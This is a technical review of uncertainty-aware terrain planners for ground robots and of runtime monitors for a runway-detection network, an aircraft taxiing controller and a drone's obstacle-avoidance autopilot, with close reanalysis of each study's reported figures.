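The hardware tests were small. A toy-sized car learned from ten minutes of driving, then raced two laps five times per setting, choosing between a shortcut through fake bushes and a detour. It did best when the planner averaged the worst 80% of traction outcomes, finishing every race. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, learned from five minutes of walking and did best over six trials when the planner averaged the worst 90%. Both settings are close to averaging all outcomes. In simulation, extreme caution made the results worse because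 the planner predicted so little movement that it could not find a way to the goal.

In another six trials, the Spot met vegetation much taller than any in its training data. It reached its goals faster and without human help when it avoided flagged ground. Otherwise, people had to steer it out of places where it got stuck.

### Falling back on physics

Avoiding everything unfamiliar can be too cautious, as McAllister and colleagues argued about ceilings of a new colour. A robot that has only driven on flat floors has no data about ramps, yet simple physics predicts fairly well how a ramp will tilt it. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the flat prior with physical rules. Traction falls linearly with slope on hard ground and with plant height in vegetation, and the heights under the wheels determine the robot's tilt. With the team's 20-centimetre limit on plant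 height, a 5-centimetre plant gives a traction of 0.75 and a 15-centimetre plant 0.25.

The table shows an invented example with three traction ranges. The network predicts 10% low, 10% medium and 80% high, while the physical rule for this steep patch gives 70%, 20% and 10%. The prior counts as 3 observations.

| Method and terrain | Evidence n | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVORA, familiar | 97 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.6% |
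| EVORA, unfamiliar | 0.3 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| PIETRA, familiar | 97 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 77.9% |
| PIETRA, unfamiliar | 0.3 | 64.5% | 19.1% | 16.4% |

PIETRA relies almost entirely on its prior, a physical rule, when the ground is unfamiliar, and hardly uses it when the ground is familiar. The planner can therefore cross a gentle new slope and avoid a steep one.

The team trained a small car for ten minutes on flat concrete and turf, then sent it towards a goal past a ramp and tall fake bushes, 20 times per method. PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physical rules alone four times. EVORA failed because the car turned wide around unfamiliar ground and left the arena. The counts are too small to rank the methods. If PIETRA and the physical rules were equally likely to fail, PIETRA would have at most one of their five combined failures about one time in six.

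### TravSUITE: filling in the unseen ground

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, published in October, applied these ideas to a full-size all-terrain vehicle at several metres per second. At that speed the vehicle reaches ground that its sensors have barely seen. The system from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Field AI works in four steps:

1. Map. The software divides a space around the vehicle, 100 metres square and 20 metres high, into boxes 40 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high. Each box stores laser measurements, along with descriptions of the matching pixels from general-purpose image networks. The map accumulates as the vehicle moves.
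2. Filling in. Bushes and rises hide part of the ground. In a recorded drive, however, later scans reveal what was hidden earlier, so the software can build the complete map afterwards. The network learns to predict that complete map from the incomplete one. Engineers call this inpainting.
3. Cost. The network learns costs from about four hours of expert driving, through inverse reinforcement learning. The planner finds the cheapest route to a point 50 metres along the expert's route. Training then raises the cost of ground that only the planner used and lowers the cost of ground that only the expert used, and repeats this until the routes are similar.
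4. Distribution. For each cell the network outputs probabilities for 32 cost values between 0 and 5. The planner can use their average or their CVaR.

The planner becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it is moving slowly. Each time the software checks the speed, it moves one step towards caution if the vehicle is going faster than 5 metres per second, and one step away if it is going slower than 2. At the most cautious setting the planner averages the worst fifth of the cost distribution, and at the least cautious it uses the plain average. Moving between these settings takes 40 steps, or about eight seconds if the software takes a step in each of its roughly five cycles per second.

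The rule suits a vehicle that has stopped because its map exaggerates a danger, but if the vehicle is slow because the danger is real, the rule makes it take more risks. In the field test, the planner stayed at maximum caution for most of the course and became less cautious in dense vegetation.

### What the ablations and the field test support

Triest and colleagues first compared versions of their system on recorded drives, measuring how far the planned route was from the expert's. Filling in the map (inpainting) cut this distance from 1.77 to 1.39 in an unseen part of the main site, and from 1.54 to 1.40 at a second site. Using only the latest scan instead of the accumulated map raised the distance to 1.51 and 1.45. Without inpainting, a smaller network did better than the large one, so the benefit did not come from network size. The learned costs mattered less, since a hand-designed cost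 formula applied to the filled-in map scored 1.46 at the main site and matched the learned costs at the second.

These comparisons favour inpainting, but they did not include CVaR, and distance from a human's route is a weak predictor of closed-loop driving performance. The field test evaluated both CVaR and closed-loop driving on a single course of about 1.4 kilometres with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator took over only if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The team counted each takeover as an intervention and kept a separate count of those due to an obstacle collision.

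| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |
| Inpainting, hand-designed costs | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Inpainting, learned costs, plain average | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| Inpainting, learned costs, CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |

Triest and colleagues report 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speed. The 80% appears to come from adding interventions and collisions, which gives five errors for the version without inpainting and one for the full system. This counts one collision twice, because the interventions already include collisions. Interventions alone fell from four to one, or 75%. The 5% matches the increase in top speed, while average speed rose by about 4%.

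Each version seems to have driven the course once. If both versions had the same true rate of interventions, a split of at least four to one in favour of the full system would still occur about 19% of the time. Zero collisions in 1.4 kilometres is compatible with a true rate of about two per kilometre.

The effect of CVaR is clearer in one incident than in the totals. Traffic cones stood on the trail, and the training data contained none. The version that used the average cost drove at the cones, and the hand-designed formula barely distinguished them from tall grass. With CVaR, the cones' cost was high enough that the vehicle went around them through the grass, though its average speed was 6% lower. But the network has no separate measure of evidence like EVORA's, so an unfamiliar object won't necessarily produce a wide spread of costs. The spread might be narrow and low, in which case CVaR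 would change little. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary.

### Errors that belong together

TravSUITE's planner adds up a cost for each cell along a route, which ignores whether the cells tend to go wrong together. For example, a route might have ten stretches, each with the travel times of path B. If all ten are slow on the same trips, the slowest fifth of trips averages 140 seconds. If they are slow independently, it averages about 109 seconds. Adding the ten separate CVaRs gives 140 seconds in both cases, so the planner overstates the risk of a route whose dangers are unrelated.

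The problem is worse for slopes and steps, which depend on differences between neighbouring heights. Suppose the estimated height of each 20-centimetre cell has a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the difference between two neighbours has a typical error of 14 centimetres, equivalent to a false slope of 35 degrees. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the typical error falls to 3 centimetres, or 9 degrees.

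*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) handles this by sampling whole surfaces. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby heights are correlated, to the laser data and draws many complete surfaces from it. It computes slope, roughness and step height on each surface, converts them to a cost, and then takes the average and spread of the costs.

The order matters because a cost computed from the average surface can be far too low. If the ground a metre ahead is equally likely to be a metre higher or a metre lower, the average surface is flat, although both possible surfaces slope at 45 degrees. The same error occurs at a cliff edge, where the average surface continues at the same height over the unseen ground beyond.

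Zuo and colleagues add a multiple of the spread to the average cost, much as Kahn and colleagues did with collision scores, rather than using CVaR. They tested several multiples next to a simulated cliff, ten runs each, on two routes.

| Cost used by the planner | Success, easier route | Success, harder route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 20% | 0% |
| Average cost over sampled surfaces | 80% | 0% |
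| The same plus 0.84 × spread | 80% | 20% |
| The same plus 1.645 × spread | 90% | 90% |

On the easier route, most of the improvement came from sampling whole surfaces. On the harder one, sampling without a penalty for spread made no difference, and the robot fell off in all ten runs. On mountainous ground without hidden drops, every version in the table succeeded in every run, so those tests don't show whether one multiple is better than another.

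A real robot also reached a goal behind a mound of loose soil in each of three trials by driving around the mound. In a fourth, it started too close to the mound and drove up it, because the planner rated the slope better than the alternative. A supervisor stopped it. The laser measures shape and cannot detect that soil is loose, so the uncertainty in the heights does not reflect this danger. A traction model like EVORA's could learn it, provided that the robot had driven on loose soil before.

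### What the vehicle does under its own controller

The methods described so far judge either the ground or the robot's motion under assumed traction. *EGT* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026), published in November, instead predicts whether a given vehicle and controller will complete a given path. Limits on tilt misjudge both a vehicle that tilts sharply for a moment but recovers and one that stays level but slides sideways into a ditch.

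The team recorded 8,808 simulated drives on seven terrains. A network learned from them to generate the vehicle's motion, given the path, the terrain and an estimate of how the wheels will touch the ground. It generates 30 motions for each new path. A motion succeeds if the vehicle stays within 1 metre of the path and completes at least 80% of it. The planner accepts a path if at least 24 of the 30 motions succeed, then ranks the accepted paths partly by CVaR, here the average sideways error and lost progress over the worst tenth of outcomes.

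In 650 simulated drives on new terrain, 598 succeeded and 52 failed. EGT wrongly rejected 13 of the 598 good paths (2.2%), whereas a 45-degree limit on tilt rejected 35%. Accepting a bad path is the more serious error for safety. EGT accepted four of the 52 bad paths (7.7%) and the tilt limit accepted seven. With so few bad paths, EGT's true rate of accepting them could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%, so its advantage over the tilt limit on this error is uncertain.

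As part of a complete planner, EGT failed in five of 150 simulated runs, while two earlier methods failed in 56 and 64. The vehicle stops for about a second to plan each stretch. In three real outdoor trials, the system correctly rejected paths into a lamp post and a low branch. The model assumes hard ground and would need retraining for a different vehicle or controller.

### Who chooses the risk level, and what the tail contains

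Fan and colleagues leave the risk level to the mission's requirements or the user's preference. In the later systems, researchers set it themselves. PIETRA's car always averaged the worst half of outcomes, TravSUITE's rule sets the level according to speed, and ProTrav's default corresponds to 95% confidence. The choice can decide whether a robot survives. On ProTrav's harder cliff route, success ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the multiple. A value that works at a cliff can make a robot needlessly slow elsewhere, and EVORA's best settings were far less cautious than ProTrav's.

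To choose sensibly, a user would need to know what the cost measures. Unlike EVORA's traction, TravSUITE's cost has no physical meaning, because it describes what expert drivers avoided. It also cannot exceed 5, so a thick bush and a cliff could both receive the maximum, even though the bush would only scratch the paint and the cliff would destroy the vehicle. The average of the worst fifth would then be the same for both.

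Expert drivers rarely crash, so their recordings show which ground they avoided but hardly ever what would have happened there, and more hours of careful driving would not fix this. The upper end of TravSUITE's cost distribution therefore reflects uncertainty about what an expert would do, which is related to the probability of an accident but not the same as it.

Even with recorded failures, a small sample can miss the tail. The worst tenth of EGT's 30 motions is three motions. If a path fails 5% of the time, 30 samples from the correct distribution would contain no failure in 21% of cases. At a 1% failure rate, that rises to 74%. In Mundane and colleagues' own calibration check, the network rated 485 paths as certain to succeed, meaning that all 30 sampled motions succeeded. Of those paths, 481 actually succeeded. The other four were the four bad paths that the planner accepted, so raising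 the required probability from 80% to 100% would have caught none of them.

Simulators can produce more examples of failure without wrecking vehicles, and EGT relies on one. But its simulated terrains all had hard surfaces, so its training data include nothing like the loose soil where a supervisor had to stop ProTrav's robot.

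## A runway detector with three monitors

The off-road planners build uncertainty into the robot's decisions, whereas a runtime monitor leaves the network unchanged and rejects outputs that look unreliable. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands. On ordinary images, the monitors together caught about half of the network's errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images.

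### Finding the runway

The network is a small version of YOLO, a family of networks that draw rectangles around objects in an image. This one detects only runways, and other software could compute the aircraft's position from the rectangle. The training images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing pictures generated with Google Earth Studio. Of LARD's 12,212 training images, the team kept only the 7,868 that show the view from a position where the system is supposed to work.

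They trained the network on images of 22 runways and checked its progress on images of five others. Splitting by runway matters because images of the same runway look very similar, so a network can do well on a runway from its training data and still fail to find a new one.

A rectangle counts as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Most applications require 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7. For two rectangles of the same size, a sideways shift of a tenth of their width gives 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, which passes, while a shift of a fifth gives 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, which fails. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a wrong rectangle.

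### What each monitor checks

The operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight, the usual runway markings, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path. The ODD monitor is a set of rules that covers only the cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and the nose must point between 0 and 8 degrees down. If any of these six values is out of range, the software rejects the image before the network processes it.

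The monitor does not check weather or light, because the dataset does not include them. In an aircraft, the six numbers would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. If satellite navigation failed and the aircraft had to rely on its camera, it might therefore lose this monitor too.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor computes four numbers from the image alone: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each number, the team fitted a statistical curve to the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1% at each end. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers falls outside the remaining range. With the 1% cuts, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected 19% of the test images, which suggests that they differed noticeably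 from the training images.

The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor runs after the network. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right, and this monitor looks for signs that an input lies outside it:

1. For each rectangle that the network draws, the software reads a list of internal numbers from the layer just before the output.
2. Before deployment, the team collected these lists from the training images and kept only those that belonged to correct rectangles.
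3. They sorted the lists into groups of similar ones and drew a "box" around each group, which consists of the smallest and largest value of every number.
4. In operation, the software rejects a detection whose list falls outside all the boxes.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and in one group the first ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from −1 to 1. A detection with the values (4, 0.5) passes, but one with (4, 3) does not unless it fits another box. The boxes are quick to check but crude, because this one also accepts (5, 1) even if no correct detection combined those two extremes.

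### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues score the monitors with three measures that Joris Guérin and co-authors proposed in 2022. Each is a share of all the test images:

- Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

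Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Both measures weight all errors equally, although a misplaced runway matters more at 150 metres than at 5 kilometres. They also count every rejection as preventing harm, but whether it does depends on the fallback. For a landing aircraft, the fallback might be handing over to the pilot or breaking off the approach.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and the network made errors on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

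| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
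| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images (9.7 + 31.1), but the network is wrong on only about a quarter of those (9.7/40.8 = 24%). It is still wrong on 17.7% of the 59.2% they accept, which is not much better than the 20.2% error rate without any monitor. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, so the three monitors catch only 1.5 percentage points more than random rejection.

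Most of that gain comes from the OMS monitor. The network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected and 18% of those it accepted. The other two monitors hardly separate the images the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The error rate was 22% outside the approach cone and 20% inside it, and the gap was about as small for the OOD monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the availability cost from 20.3% to 31.1% without making the network any more reliable on the accepted images.

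Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the safety gain from combining them comes close to the sum of their separate gains. For all three monitors, the combined gain is 9.7 points and the sum is 12.7. But three monitors that caught errors independently would together gain about 10.2 points, so these monitors overlap about as much as chance would predict. Their needless rejections add up in the same way.

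The scoring is somewhat harsh on the ODD monitor. An aircraft outside the cone should not be using the system, so rejecting its images is correct even when the network finds the runway. The test also scores each image separately, but a landing aircraft receives a stream of images and could use its last good estimate during a short gap.

A much simpler check, rejecting every image in which the network drew no rectangle, might have done as well as the three monitors. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its rectangles were correct. This works out at about 0.9 rectangles per image, so the network drew no rectangle on at least one image in ten. Every test image contained a runway, so these were all errors. Rejecting them would have caught about ten points of errors, roughly as many as the three monitors together, without rejecting any good images. The OMS monitor has nothing to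 inspect when there is no rectangle, and its safety gain of 4 points implies that it accepted most of these images.

That estimate is approximate because the published figures do not quite agree. If the network found 78.1% of the runways, it made errors on at least 21.9% of the images, not 20.2%. The team may have computed the two figures at different confidence thresholds. The rule would also miss the more dangerous errors, in which the network draws a rectangle in the wrong place.

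### Noise, blur and fog

In another test, the team corrupted all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. The corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect them, and the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
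|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under heavy noise and heavy defocus blur because it rejected every image. This is sensible under heavy noise, when the network is wrong four times out of five. But under light noise the network is still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice, but their frequency depends on where the aircraft flies. An operator at a foggy airport would often lose guidance, and might want it most on those days.

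Frosted-glass blur is the exception. At light and medium strength, the OOD monitor rejected about 19% of the images, almost the same share as without corruption. This blur probably changes the four image statistics too little to push them out of range, although it nearly doubled the network's error rate at medium strength. The images the monitor accepted had an error rate of 41%, slightly higher than the 39% for all the blurred images.

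The OMS monitor did worse. Under heavy noise, it rejected 46% of the images that the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because heavy noise stops the network from drawing any rectangle, so the monitor has nothing to check. Dario and colleagues explain more generally that the monitor uses the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. They recommend first removing clearly corrupted images with the OOD monitor, then using the OMS monitor for finer judgements.

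### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Ferreira and colleagues want a monitor judged by whether it catches the network's wrong answers, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. Many researchers instead test whether a monitor can tell images from the training dataset apart from images of another kind. Joris Guérin, one of Ferreira's co-authors, and three others objected to that test for the same reason in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). Sinha and colleagues also make this point about unfamiliar and familiar inputs.

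The runway tests show both mismatches. In heavy fog, the OOD monitor classed 95% of the images as unfamiliar, yet the network was right on about 70% of those. Among the ordinary images that passed both the ODD and OOD monitors, the network was wrong on 19.5%. These errors happened inside the approach cone, in images with normal brightness, colour, entropy and edges.

Four image statistics also capture little of an image's content. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unfamiliar position, and call such a change a semantic shift. An overturned truck may be about as bright and colourful as an upright one, so a monitor like this one would probably accept the image.

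Many OOD detectors instead compute a score from the network's values. The simplest score is the highest softmax percentage, with a low percentage treated as a warning. But raw outputs of 6, 1 and 0 and raw outputs of 2, −3 and −4 both give the first category 99%, even though the evidence for every category is weaker in the second set.

The energy score keeps that information. For raw scores s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

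E = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

The energy is −6.0 for the first set of scores and −2.0 for the second. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so the second image is more suspicious.

Distance scores compare the network's internal numbers with those from training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far each number deviates from its mean relative to its usual spread. Suppose one number has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the two vary independently. An input with the values (13, 0) then has a distance of 3, while (10, 5) has a distance of only 1, although its raw deviation is larger. Another distance score uses the distance to the closest training examples.

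Most of these scores were designed for networks that sort images into categories, and not all of them work for a detector. With a single category, such as "runway", softmax always gives 100%. The runway network instead assigns each rectangle a separate confidence value, and the team discards rectangles with a confidence below 0.695.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD monitor for checks on the input alone. They class all of these scores as OMS monitors, even though the scores' inventors mostly called them OOD detectors. An odd internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading a normal one, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

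### Learning from failures of the whole system

A wrong answer from the network may do no harm, because the aircraft may correct itself a moment later. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) therefore trained a monitor to recognise images that lead to an accident. They tested it on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet estimates from wing-camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

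The team produced the training labels automatically:

1. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million states (101 × 101 × 101). For each state, the X-Plane flight simulator drew the camera image, and TaxiNet's estimates gave the steering command.
2. From these commands, the software computed how close the aircraft would come to the runway's edge in the next eight seconds. If it would cross the edge, the state belongs to the failure set.
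3. They repeated this for 12 conditions, which combined three runways, two times of day, and clear or overcast skies.
4. They drew 20,000 random states per condition and labelled each image by whether its state was in the failure set. An image classifier then learned from the 240,000 labelled images.

If an aircraft starts 3 metres from the edge and drifts over it within eight seconds, the image at its starting point is labelled dangerous, even if TaxiNet's error there is small. If an aircraft starts 1 metre from the edge and steers back, its image is labelled safe, even if TaxiNet's error is large.

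When Gupta and colleagues labelled images by the size of TaxiNet's error instead, they found that some states with large errors led to no failure, while small errors in other states grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the error threshold did not solve the problem. They also tried an ensemble of five networks, but the networks agreed on the wrong answer in some failure states and disagreed in some safe states near the middle of the runway.

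The trained monitor was tested at a new time of day on the three known runways and at two new airports. It flagged 90% to 97% of the dangerous images. In San Francisco, one of the new airports, it caught about 90% of them and classified about 90% of all images correctly, so it must have flagged roughly a tenth of the harmless ones. It flagged views close to the runway's edge by day, but accepted a similar view at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet.

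The fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, so a false alarm has little effect. The monitor and TaxiNet together process about 25 images a second, so if every image were flagged, the aircraft would need about 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. In one test condition, the fallback reduced the failure set from 25.75% of the states to 18.24%. Most of the failures remained, perhaps partly because the aircraft slows down so gradually. The team also retrained TaxiNet on the failures, which shrank the failure set in a preliminary test.

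Like the network it checks, the monitor can fail on images unlike those it was trained on. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the monitor missed many of the resulting failures because none of its training runways had such lines. The monitor also makes mistakes near the boundary of the failure set, where almost identical images can lead to different outcomes.

The method would be hard to apply directly to landing. A taxiing aircraft needs only three numbers to describe its state, but the landing cone uses six. A grid with 101 steps for each of the six would have about a trillion states per condition, and the simulator would have to draw an image for every state.

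### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out what it expects of monitors in a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). A visual landing system and an automatic taxiing system are among the paper's worked examples. Its objectives ask developers to design the system so that it can:

- indicate how confident it is in the learned component's output, based on actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty;
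- monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution;
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- monitor whether its confidence stays within the specified level.

The developer must also ensure that the monitoring results are recorded. The requirement to check both range and distribution corresponds to Dario and colleagues' ODD and OOD monitors, and the requirements on outputs and confidence come closest to their OMS monitor. The objectives don't specify how many errors a monitor must catch or how many good outputs it may reject. Dario and colleagues report that the availability of their monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use.

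The concept paper states that it is not definitive guidance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the concept paper also gives developers little help in translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. It covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, which EASA (2026) calls Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention, such as fully autonomous flight.

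EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones' controllers. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. AVweb reported in September 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to comments on its November proposal. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

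## A drone autopilot watched for erratic behaviour

The runway monitors examine images or a network's internal values. A monitor can instead examine only the commands that steer the robot. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, called Superialist, for drones that run PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot.

The drone avoids obstacles with PX4's conventional path-planning software, and the only learned part of the system is the monitor that detects erratic behaviour.

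The autopilot plans a route as a stream of waypoints, each with a position and a heading (the direction the drone's nose points), without accounting for obstacles. A separate module, PX4-Avoidance, compares the waypoints with measurements from the drone's camera and changes any that lead too close to an obstacle. Superialist reads only the waypoints that leave this module, not images, obstacle positions or motor signals.

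### Hesitation as a warning sign

When PX4-Avoidance finds no clear way through, its commands often contradict each other. The drone turns left, then right, then left again, and hardly advances. Khatiri and colleagues call this "decision uncertainty", which they define as the likelihood that the control system makes inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory decisions within a short time.

Decision uncertainty describes behaviour that an outsider could observe, whatever its cause, whereas aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty concern why a model's answer may be wrong. The monitor could therefore, in principle, work with any planner that outputs headings, learned or not, but Khatiri and colleagues tested it only on PX4-Avoidance.

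### From headings to an alarm

The team tried feeding the monitor positions as well as headings, but with positions the network overfitted to its training flights. They kept only the heading, which turned out to be the best single sign of hesitation. The drone has one forward-facing camera, so it has to rotate to look around, and it rotates a lot when it is stuck. The monitor works in five steps:

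1. Clean the angles. PX4 records headings between −180 and 180 degrees, so a 10-degree turn from 175 degrees looks like a jump of 350. The software adds or subtracts 360 degrees to remove such jumps.
2. Cut the flight into windows. Each window holds 25 headings from five seconds of flight, and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds. The software subtracts the window's average, so hesitation looks the same whether the drone faces north or east.
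3. Reproduce the window. An autoencoder, the type of network that redrew camera images for the ground robots, compresses the 25 numbers into a shorter code and rebuilds them from it.
4. Measure the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original headings and the rebuilt ones.
5. Average this error over four consecutive windows, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 0.3.

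The error works as a warning because the autoencoder learned only from normal flight. The team trained it on 17,191 windows in which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from any obstacle for the next 50 seconds. As a result, it rebuilds steady headings and ordinary turns well but other patterns badly.

Suppose the drone turns smoothly from 0.4 radians (23 degrees) left of its average heading to 0.4 radians right of it, and the network rebuilds every value to within 0.05. The error is then at most 0.05² = 0.0025. If the heading instead flips back and forth between 0.8 radians left and 0.8 radians right, a network that was not trained on this pattern might return values near zero, giving an error of about 0.8² = 0.64, more than twice the threshold.

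Averaging over four windows prevents alarms at planned turns, where the error briefly peaks. But four overlapping windows span 12.5 seconds, so a danger that develops in a second or two may be over before the average rises.

There is no standard for how much hesitation is normal in a drone, so the team chose the threshold from the training data. Most windows had errors below 0.05 and few exceeded 0.2. The threshold flagged 39 training windows from four flights, and the team inspected all four flights and judged them erratic.

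### What the labelled flights showed

Khatiri and colleagues simulated about 5,000 flights past two boxes. A search program kept moving, resizing and rotating the boxes to bring the drone closer to them and to make its path vary from run to run. The team simulated each layout nine times because the simulated sensors and the planner are partly random.

The results come from far fewer flights. The team trained the network on 767 flights from the most varied batch and tested it on the batch's other 189, plus 542 flights from an earlier study. Three of the paper's authors labelled each of these 731 test flights by eye as safe or unsafe, and as certain or uncertain, and the team used the majority label. A flight counted as unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 1 to 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

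In the table, precision is the share of flagged flights that had the problem, and recall is the share of problem flights that the monitor flagged.

| | New flights | Flights from the earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Obstacle layouts | 21 | 53 |
| Unsafe flights that were also erratic | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Erratic flights that were also unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
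| Detecting erratic flights: precision, recall | 90%, 84% | 96%, 93% |
| Predicting unsafe flights: precision, recall | 43%, 52% | 74%, 87% |

Among the new flights, 50% of the erratic ones were unsafe, against 6% of the steady ones. Among the older flights, the figures were 74% and 4%. Superialist is good at detecting erratic flight, the task it was built for, since its alarms mostly match human judgement. It is much weaker at predicting danger, and a better autoencoder would not help much. Even a perfect detector of erratic flight would predict unsafe flights with a precision of only 50% on the new flights and 74% on the older ones.

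Some of the link between hesitation and danger may come from the labelling. The same people labelled both from the same plots, and the paper's definition of decision uncertainty includes crashing into an obstacle as a possible symptom. The margins of error, such as the 95% confidence interval of 34% to 66% for the 50% figure, are probably too narrow. The team's calculation treats all flights as independent, but the 189 new flights come from only 21 layouts.

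The first alarm came on average about 46 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle, when it was still about 3.6 metres away. The warning was this long only because a hesitating drone barely moves forward. In one flight, the alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone then hovered and turned in a small space until it entered the danger area at around 300 seconds. A drone flying towards a tree at 5 metres per second would cover 3.6 metres in less than a second.

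In both test sets, the monitor raised an alarm on about 10% of the safe flights. The rate should be lower in open air, because the search program had placed these boxes to cause trouble. False alarms still matter because Khatiri and colleagues propose using the monitor to warn a remote pilot or trigger a fail-safe. They note that US regulators have let one pilot supervise up to 20 drones. At a 10% rate, 20 safe flights would produce about two needless warnings. The team did not test whether warnings prevent collisions.

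Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RisConFix*, did test an automatic response, but to a narrower problem. Their monitor raises an alarm based on hand-written rules, for example when more than ten readings in a row are over 10 metres from the planned path. A language model then proposes new values for the autopilot's settings. In simulations with 1,421 bad combinations of settings, DeepSeek repaired 97% and Qwen 82%. Changing settings can steady a wobbling drone, but it wouldn't help one that has to find its way out from between two boxes.

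Superialist's own tests were all simulated and covered one mission with three waypoints, without wind or moving obstacles. Similar tests of this software are still common. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), an annual competition also uses PX4-Avoidance and box-shaped obstacles, and scores entrants partly on how close their obstacle layouts bring the drone to a box.

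### Steady and wrong

The drone showed no hesitation in 24 (15%) of the 163 unsafe flights in the two test sets. These 24 made up 36% of the unsafe new flights and 11% of the unsafe older ones. In the two that the paper illustrates, the drone adjusts its direction a few times and then stays on a route that passes too close to an obstacle.

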